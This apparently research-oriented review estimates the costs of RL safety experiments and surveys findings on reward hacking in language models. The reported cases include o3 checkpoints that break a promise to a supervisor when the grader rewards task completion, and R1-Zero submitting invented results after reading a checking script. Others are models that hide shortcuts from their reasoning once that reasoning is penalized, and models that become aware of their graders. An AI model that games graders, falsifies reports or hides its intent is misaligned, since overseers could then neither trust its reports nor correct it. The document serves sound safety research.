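Yuan and colleagues trained their small agents on 1,600 tasks with eight rollouts each, making 100 updates on eight B200 GPUs. Each rollout of the 7B model took an average of 355 seconds in containers, so the run must have taken at least 9.9 hours, or 79 GPU-hours, even if weight updates took no time. At $6.75 per B200-hour, that is $533. The same calculation for SWE-MiniSandbox gives 56 GPU-hours and $379, so faster sandboxes would save at least $154 in GPU time per run. These rollouts were short, with a five-minute limit on the agent's work.

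Larger agents cost far more. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied a mild form of reward exploitation at Meta. They trained a 32B model to solve programming-contest problems in a sandbox with a terminal, over as many as 72 turns. Each agent run took about 16 hours on 256 H100s:

256 GPUs × 16 hours = 4,096 GPU-hours, or $16,343 at $3.99 per GPU-hour

The true figure may be twice as high, because the team used equal numbers of training and generation workers and it is unclear from the description whether the 256 GPUs include both.

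The reward ignored large inputs, so a policy could exploit it by passing the small tests with a slow program that would exceed the time or memory limit on the large ones. Zheng and colleagues varied the input size limit across six settings and evaluated every policy on the full tests, so they could measure the exploitation without a judge. Looser rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory. Stricter rewards led to more wrong answers on hard problems, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

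One run at each of the six settings would cost about $98,000. In the study, averaging the weights of a policy trained with a loose reward and one trained with a strict reward produced models that behaved much like those trained with intermediate rewards, so two runs could replace six for this behaviour and save about $65,000. Researchers would need to check that the method works for other kinds of cheating. Writing a slow program is weaker evidence of cheating than reading a hidden answer, since the policy may not know a faster method.

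### The bill for a hypothetical safety experiment

Suppose a research group wants to know whether an 8B coding agent learns to copy fixes from a repository's history, and whether a penalty stops it. The group trains the agent with the fixes accessible, with them inaccessible, and with them accessible but a penalty for reading them. It uses five seeds for each setting, which makes 15 runs, and sets aside the equivalent of ten more for task filtering, pilots and failed runs.

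The table assumes that each run uses four H200s for three days, or 288 GPU-hours, with 64 sandboxes. If each rollout takes ten minutes, a run can complete about 27,600 of them. The prices are the September 2026 H200 price of $4.56 an hour and Orchard's price on ordinary cloud machines.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Free collection | $0 |
| GPUs | 25 runs × 288 GPU-hours × $4.56 | $32,832 |
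| Sandboxes | 25 runs × 64 sandboxes × 72 hours × $0.109 | $12,557 |
| Judge model | None, because a program detects the hack | $0 |
| Total | | $45,389 |

The total would be about $59,300 with Daytona or E2B and about $35,400 on interruptible machines. Neither figure includes salaries, such as pay for the time spent planting the loophole and checking the tasks for others. Buying 1,000 tasks at $200 each would raise the total to about $245,000.

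The group could test the idea for much less before running the full experiment. One training run would cost about $1,800. For less than $70, 1,000 rollouts from the untrained model would show how often it already reads the fix. If it did so in 4.6% of rollouts, the lowest rate at which Du and colleagues saw agents read a repository's history, about 31% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one example. If the model read the fix much less often, as was the case with hacking at the start of Wong's runs, the researchers would need more rollouts per task or a loophole that is easier to find.

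## ScaleRL: how far short runs predict long ones

Most safety groups can afford only short training runs, while large developers train for tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues tested whether they could predict a model's score much later in a run from the early part. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8B model on mathematics. The resulting training recipe, ScaleRL, combines only existing methods.

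### A curve with a ceiling

To track progress, the team held back 1,000 problems from the training set and sampled 16 answers to each after every 100 steps. They fitted a curve to the average share of correct answers:

score after C GPU-hours = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint. At four times C_mid, a run has made 80% of the possible gain if B is 1 and 94% if B is 2. At a quarter of C_mid, the figures are 20% and 6%.

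A recipe with a lower ceiling can lead early. In an invented example, two recipes both start at 0.30 and have a B of 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 500 GPU-hours, so it leads at first.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.450 | 0.476 |
| 16,000 | 0.567 | 0.513 |

The curves cross at 3,625 GPU-hours. A researcher who stopped at 2,000 and picked the recipe that was ahead would choose the worse one for a long run. Fitting both curves accurately would avoid this mistake.

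In the ScaleRL experiments, raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 rollouts lifted the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the small-batch run had made 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made 37%. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling and slowed early progress.

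### From 3,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours

The team tested ideas in short runs and ran longer ones only when a recipe proved stable. The costs below use the H100 price of $3.99, so they are probably too low for GB200s.

| Stage | GPU-hours per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| First comparisons of single design choices | 3,500–4,000 | $13,965–$15,960 |
| ScaleRL with one component removed | 16,000 | $63,840 |
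| Final run of the larger Llama-4 Scout | 50,000 | $199,500 |
| Final run of the 8B model | 100,000 | $399,000 |

The team fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each 16,000-hour run, and the rest of the run followed it closely. They also fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the final 8B run. This gave a ceiling of 0.645, while a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within the 0.02 margin of error.

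The predicted ceiling depended on the choice of formula. Fitted to the same first half, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. When the team left out more of the early data, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the other curve's stayed at 0.645.

The forecasts also depend on the run staying stable. The team's implementation of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when more and more answers ran past the length limit. Training typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers were cut off. A curve fitted before the breakdown would have predicted further improvement, so a researcher needs to watch the share of cut-off answers as well as the score.

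The team compared PipelineRL, the source of the in-flight updates that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, with an older method in which the generators produce a large batch of rollouts and the trainer then makes several updates from it. Both methods approached about the same ceiling, but PipelineRL had a substantially higher B and needed less compute to approach it, because it reduced idle time and kept the rollouts closer to the current policy.

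### Why small safety runs cannot use the curve directly

Khatri and colleagues began their fits only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because scores rose almost in a straight line before that and some runs were erratic. A run of that length costs $5,985 and uses 125 times as much compute as one of Wong's 12-hour runs on Qwen3-4B.

The threshold is a rule of thumb that roughly matches one pass through the training problems. A smaller model with short answers could get through its data with much less compute. Wong's runs made about three passes, but they lasted only 200 steps. Measuring every 100 steps, as Khatri and colleagues did, would give two points after the start, too few to fit three unknowns. To try the method, a safety group would have to test its policy far more often and check the forecasts against some longer runs of its own.

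A fitted curve also applies only to one model and one set of training data. Llama-4 Scout passed the 8B model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies models trained on chess, likewise found that the performance a policy can reach depends partly on its pretraining.

### What an average score leaves out

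The curve predicts the average score on problems like those in training. Nothing in it predicts when a new behaviour will appear.

Each point on the curve averages 16,000 answers. Qwen3-4B first attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers. A behaviour that rare would appear in about 14 of the 16,000 and could change the average by at most 0.0009. Even ten times as many would change it by less than the margin of error on the ceiling. If hacking then became common, the score would rise as though the policy had become better at the task. A behaviour that earns no extra reward, such as a change in how the model writes its reasoning, might never affect the curve.

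In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, for example, the word "wait" became frequent only late in training. Someone who studied the first half of the run might have forecast the model's accuracy well and still missed this.

Researchers can instead fit a curve to the frequency of the behaviour itself, much as Deng and colleagues used a simulator to predict the onset of hacking. But they can't forecast a behaviour this way if they haven't thought to measure it.

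Even for ordinary scores, forecasts are less reliable when the test differs from the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, with and without some coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, the ScaleRL curve and one with no ceiling that rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

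Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the fit was no guide to which would better predict later steps. The run with only mathematics then stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics and for average scores but unreliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar problem in their small-batch runs, which stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-back problems kept rising.

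### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether long training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes them more reliable, a researcher could in principle find every future behaviour by sampling enough answers from the starting model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the second view. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The pattern held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

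They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 new mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer problems when allowed 256 attempts at each. On AIME 2024, another trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

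Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once. The coding results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

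Yue and colleagues' result does not hold for every model. They tested Qwen and Llama models from SimpleRL-Zoo, among others, but the trained Mistral model from the same project stayed well ahead of its base model over 128 attempts. They also left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

### ProRL's longer run

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) tested longer training. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ProRL team argued that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the policy could really explore.

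*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, describes the training. The team started from the same 1.5B model as DeepScaleR and Tina and trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The roughly 2,000 training steps took about 16,000 H100-hours, or $63,840 at $3.99 per H100-hour.

When the team extended the first run unchanged, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They ended up with eight successive runs. Between some of them, they reset the reference model for the KL penalty to a recent copy of the policy. They also changed the data, the rewards, the group size and the length limit. No one could have predicted these decisions from a curve fitted to the first run, and the project does not isolate the effect of training time.

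Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, since the starting model consistently put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. The trained model still made little progress on some of the harder puzzle types, which the team attributed to missing skills or knowledge. These average scores do not show whether the model gained new abilities, because using old ones more reliably would also raise them.

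A follow-up, *BroRL* (2025), increased the number of rollouts per prompt instead of the number of steps. Khatri and colleagues found that group size made little difference when they kept the total batch fixed, so any benefit from larger groups may depend on generating more rollouts overall.

### The dispute in 2026

Later work suggests that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

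Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the policy can already solve. If it succeeds in one attempt out of eight, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but does make the policy's answers less varied. When the team trained only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so they used a reward that pushes the policy away from wrong answers.)

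A problem that the policy failed 256 times may still have been within reach, because the true success rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. The restricted-training experiment is better evidence because it changed which problems the policy learned from and measured the result.

Studies also disagree about the timing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Chen and colleagues saw nearly the reverse, with most newly solvable problems appearing early and the losses building up later. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They used a single training set, so ProRL's more varied tasks may explain the difference.

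Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics tests but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used one that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new methods, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

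Some support for the sharpening view comes from a model's internal activations. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained probes to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the activations of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points in training. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model evidently did not develop a clearer internal representation of mistakes, but the study covered only one small model, which could have improved in ways the probes did not measure.

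The two views may be closer than they appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making single steps more reliable lets a model solve long problems it previously could not. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the task in about 0.004% of attempts, so a researcher who samples 256 attempts has less than a 1% chance of seeing even one success. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts, even though it could already do each step sometimes before training.

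The same arithmetic applies to an exploit that takes many steps, so agents are the most worrying case. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained over several turns kept outperforming their base models as the number of attempts grew. For such agents, failing to find a behaviour in the base model is poor evidence that long training will not produce it.

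### Extrapolating from early checkpoints

Another way to look ahead is to predict the trained model itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights change in nearly a straight line during reinforcement learning. They took two saved copies of a model and continued the line between them:

predicted weights = early weights + β × (later weights − early weights)

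A β of 3 triples the change between the two copies. The model predicted from DeepScaleR's checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 scored highest on AIME 2024 when extrapolated to about step 900. Beyond that, errors in the estimated direction grew and accuracy fell.

Alternating real training with extrapolation worked better over long distances. When each 20 real steps were followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training took 1,100, about 6.1 times as many. The saving was smaller for a target of 40%, which the best schedule reported reached in 900 real steps, 1.6 times as fast as ordinary training.

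Wang and colleagues read the straight lines as support for the sharpening view, because later training mostly amplifies changes that began early. If they are right, extrapolation could give early warning of behaviours that training has already started to reinforce. It would be less useful for behaviours the policy has not yet produced. The lines also curved near entropy collapse, when the policy's answers lose most of their variety, so the method may fail just as the training dynamics change.

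They tested accuracy in mathematics and coding, not misbehaviour, but Wong's environment would allow a cheap test of whether the method predicts hacking. A researcher could extrapolate from the model at steps 0 and 60, before hacking rises sharply, to step 180 and check whether the predicted model hacks. Training ten seeds to step 200 for comparison would cost about $480. Only about 14 of the 15,360 rollouts in the first 60 steps would be attempts to hack, so the test would show whether so few are enough to set the direction of training.

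## Behaviour observed in the laboratories' long training runs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their models with far more reinforcement learning than an outside safety group can pay for, and they have reported behaviours from those runs that small experiments have mostly not shown. The length of the runs is only one possible reason. The laboratories also use large models and varied environments. They save checkpoints and read the model's reasoning too, so they may notice behaviours that nobody has looked for in small runs.

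### Reward-seeking in o3

A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They used four checkpoints from one run of capabilities training for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training.

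The team used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Anthropic and AISI used to teach models about hacks. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on different documents. The first copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader favoured list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users favoured ordinary loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

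Describing only one party's preference gave misleading results. In an early trial, the team gave documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions to a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. When the two parties' preferences directly conflict, the model can't please both.

The team tested three aspects of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Four parties make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned copies. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents and then gave about 300 answers in each of 14 tests. This produced about 151,000 answers per checkpoint, three times as many as one of Wong's training runs generated.

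For each pair of copies, the team calculated a gap in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model follows a style when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it follows the same style when the other party prefers it. A positive gap means the model favours the grader. On average across the 14 tests, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

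The clearest figures come from a test of honesty. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise and the log-odds gap calculated from those shares.

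| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read the documents as it did afterwards, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

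The trend in coding style was less even. It was strong on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises with tools and on tasks that involved an ethical dilemma. The team also examined whether later checkpoints absorb documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and found that these explanations did not account for the rise.

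A bigger limitation is that all four checkpoints come from one run. The error bars cover chance variation in the answers, but not how much the trend would differ if OpenAI trained o3 again with another seed.

### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning to hack. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120B and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

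Reward-seeking can therefore increase outside a large developer's main training run. But GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's post-training, and it favoured the grader before Redwood started training it. Redwood's training may have amplified a tendency that the longer run had created. Many small experiments also start from a finished model, so their results depend partly on a laboratory's earlier training.

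Olmo 3 allows a cleaner test because Ai2 released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the contrastive method to these versions and found no such effect, in work done during a training course in alignment research.

This result is more informative than a lack of reports about small runs, because someone looked for the behaviour and did not find it. It does not show what Olmo's training lacked, because OpenAI has not published o3's size, training compute or list of environments. Any of these could explain the difference, as could a weaker understanding of the documents.

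### How a trait can spread without a reward for it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be anything measurable in a rollout, such as whether the model mentions its grader.

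*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a policy that copies its own rollouts in proportion to their reward, the equation is:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

In an invented example, 10% of a policy's rollouts mention the grader. Those rollouts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the average reward is 0.42. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.018. Dividing 0.018 by 0.42 gives 0.043, so the share of rollouts that mention the grader rises from 10% to 14.3% in one round. The mentions spread because they are more common in successful rollouts, even though the grader doesn't check for them.

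*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a constructed task in which the experimenters set how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with good answers. The paper's covariance equation closely tracked the trait's frequency over repeated GRPO updates. The paper also reports that a trait cannot spread if no rollout has it, because the covariance is then zero.

Apollo Research's framework also predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a run of 10,000 updates is divided evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can benefit from 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it can benefit from only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases.

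*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, supports the same conclusion. In it, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is rarer at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

EleutherAI's models learned slowly in its testbed of 26 exploits, which fits half of the prediction. The group did not measure whether the models had started to follow graders more generally. A test using the contrastive documents could show this.

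A small group could test the prediction by varying the number of environments while keeping the number of steps fixed. At Wong's 12 GPU-hours per run, three levels of variety with ten seeds each would cost about $1,400, plus the cost of measuring reward-seeking afterwards. A null result would be hard to interpret, because a 4-billion-parameter model may barely represent the concept of a grader.

### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

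DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published transcripts from o3's training in which ordinary words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" have unclear meanings. Researchers who read a model's reasoning to check for cheating have less evidence to work with when that reasoning becomes hard to understand.

A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whatever words led to it. Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows unlimited drift in a model's language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning that researchers could not draw out of the base model.

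The novelty of the task is a more likely cause of drift than the length of the run or the size of the model. Laboratories may see more drift because they train on more problems that their base models can't solve. Small experiments often use school mathematics that Qwen models can already partly do, which is a poor choice for studying drift.

An impossible task would not work either, because GRPO would have no successes to learn from. A researcher could start with easier versions of the task or reward partial progress. The run would not need to be long if Koller's explanation is right.

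Gnani.AI's model drifted into English within 40 steps, though its answers were still readable. An unrewarded feature of the text can therefore shift in a small run.

Koller also proves that limiting drift limits the reward a policy can expect. DeepSeek saw this kind of loss when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language and performance fell slightly. The theorem does not show that the loss is always large, and a developer might accept a small one in exchange for reasoning that people can check.

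### More reasoning about tests and graders

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to describe a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described in the prompt, such as whether a task is a test or what a hidden grader will check. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

Such reasoning became more common during the part of o3's training that Højmark and colleagues studied. It also increased when OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though OpenAI has not investigated that case in depth.

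Model size cannot explain a rise within one run, because the model stays the same size throughout. That leaves the length of training and the environments. Comparing checkpoints does not separate these two explanations, because a laboratory can change the mix of environments during the run.

Counting how often the model writes about graders can also miss changes in what it does. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without any stated reasoning about graders. These rates were also almost the same for the two checkpoints, although the checkpoints behaved very differently in the promise test.

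Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal activations of Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads these activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented more and less hackable environments differently, and the difference grew during training. Outsiders can't repeat these measurements without access to the models' activations.

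Few small experiments could have found this behaviour. Wong trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off. The prompts in Wong's experiment and in Countdown-Code also mention the tests, so a model that discusses them may only be repeating its instructions.

Researchers have looked for growing test awareness mainly at scale, so the evidence does not show that it occurs only at scale. A first step would be to sample reasoning from Ai2's checkpoints on tasks that do not mention grading. At Olmo's average answer length and Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B, 10,000 answers from each of ten checkpoints of the 7B model would cost about $880.

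### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalizing a reasoning model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and continue cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar result from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

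A small calculation shows why this can happen. Say that a successful shortcut earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and mentioning the shortcut costs half a point. One group contains a silent shortcut, an open shortcut and two failures:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Silent shortcut | 1 | +1.51 |
| Open shortcut | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.90 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.90 |

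GRPO reinforces both shortcuts, but it reinforces the one the policy doesn't mention five times as strongly. The penalty has therefore changed what the policy writes more than how it behaves.

This process needs a policy that already takes some shortcuts without mentioning them, as the model in Google's account did. It doesn't obviously need a long run, a large model or many environments. Even in the short runs by Wong and colleagues, hacks shifted towards a form that one judge was worse at catching, though this was a change in the answers rather than in penalized reasoning.

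Wong's environment could test this directly, because a program identifies hacks from the code, regardless of what the model writes beforehand. A researcher could switch Qwen3-4B's reasoning back on and train it with and without a penalty for discussing the loophole. If reasoning made each run four times as expensive, ten seeds for each condition would cost about $3,800. The experiment would also show whether a stronger penalty stops the hacking or just hides more of it, which researchers can't determine from an accident in one laboratory run.

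### Comparing models with and without reinforcement learning

Researchers can also look for the effects of a long run by comparing finished models that share a starting point. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in a sandbox, such as finding certain records in a large log file. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts, and a program checked the logged commands for six kinds of exploit.

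DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most useful pair to compare because DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented results with an empty file.

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | On harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
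| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The difference between the DeepSeek models is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 had supervised fine-tuning, which R1-Zero lacked, and also some reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning may have made V3 more honest, in which case R1-Zero's long reinforcement learning run would explain only part of the gap. Thaman also calls the comparison observational.

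The results for each type of task deserve less weight. The confidence intervals imply about 275 scored attempts per model, or about 69 for each of the four types. A single exploit in 69 attempts would be a rate of 1.4%, so the published rates for V3, which are between 0.4% and 0.8%, cannot be simple proportions of that many attempts.

Claude Opus 4.5's result shows that heavy reinforcement learning does not always leave a model with a high exploit rate. Changes to the environment, such as restricting file access and checking each step, reduced the average exploit rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often they completed the tasks.

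Odd behaviour in a finished model may also come from an earlier stage of training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning alone: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the last two largely to the teacher model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

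A laboratory that tested only its finished model might wrongly attribute traits inherited from a teacher model to the finished model's own reinforcement learning. The teacher could have learned those traits through reinforcement learning, so one long run may affect later models that never go through it. The trend in o3 does not have this problem, because all four checkpoints come from the same run.

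Some of the laboratories' results appear in short runs. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model's behaviour on other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results in GPT-OSS 20B with a rank-32 LoRA and 100 steps of GRPO, each using 512 rollouts. If prompts averaged 200 tokens and answers 2,000, a run of this size would cost about $93 on Tinker, excluding the judge.

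The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. A researcher who tried only one of those two models might have concluded that the effect required OpenAI's scale, when using a different starting model was enough to show it.

### Using released checkpoints and laboratory partnerships

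Outsiders can study a long run without paying for it if the developer releases checkpoints. Running 36 fine-tunes of Olmo 7B, as in the o3 study, would take about 20 H100-hours and cost $79, assuming the GPUs run as fast as they did in Ai2's pretraining. Generating 151,000 answers of Olmo's average length would cost about $1,300 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B. By comparison, Ai2's final reinforcement learning run for the 7B Think model cost about $39,000.

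Ai2's releases can help separate some of the possible causes. Checkpoints from one run show what changes with longer training, and comparing the 7B and 32B models gives a rough idea of the effect of size. Neither comparison varies the environments independently, so testing the prediction about the variety of environments requires new training.

Researchers can also continue training from an early and a late checkpoint in the same hackable environment. If the late checkpoint learns to hack sooner, the long run may have prepared it to, even if it showed no sign of hacking before. If each run took the 21 GPU-hours estimated for one of AISI's runs on Olmo 7B, ten seeds from each checkpoint would cost about $1,700. Researchers would also need to compare the checkpoints' starting hacking rates and programming skill, since either could affect how soon a checkpoint learns to hack.

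Most large developers release only finished models, or none, so outside researchers need a partnership to study their checkpoints. Apollo Research and OpenAI had worked together before the o3 study. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes their tests for models that pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Apollo has since announced a pilot with OpenAI to work towards what it calls "embedded evaluations".

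Such access lets outside researchers influence which questions a laboratory asks about its own runs, but others still can't check the answers. Anyone can rerun vigji's analysis because it is public, along with the documents and test outputs, but only people with access to o3's checkpoints can repeat the work of Højmark and colleagues.

OpenAI could make that result more useful, without releasing the checkpoints, by running the same tests on a second training run. A shorter run with the same environments would help isolate the effect of length, and a run with equal compute but fewer environments would test Apollo Research's prediction. Even one extra run would show whether the rise in reward-seeking was unique to the first run.
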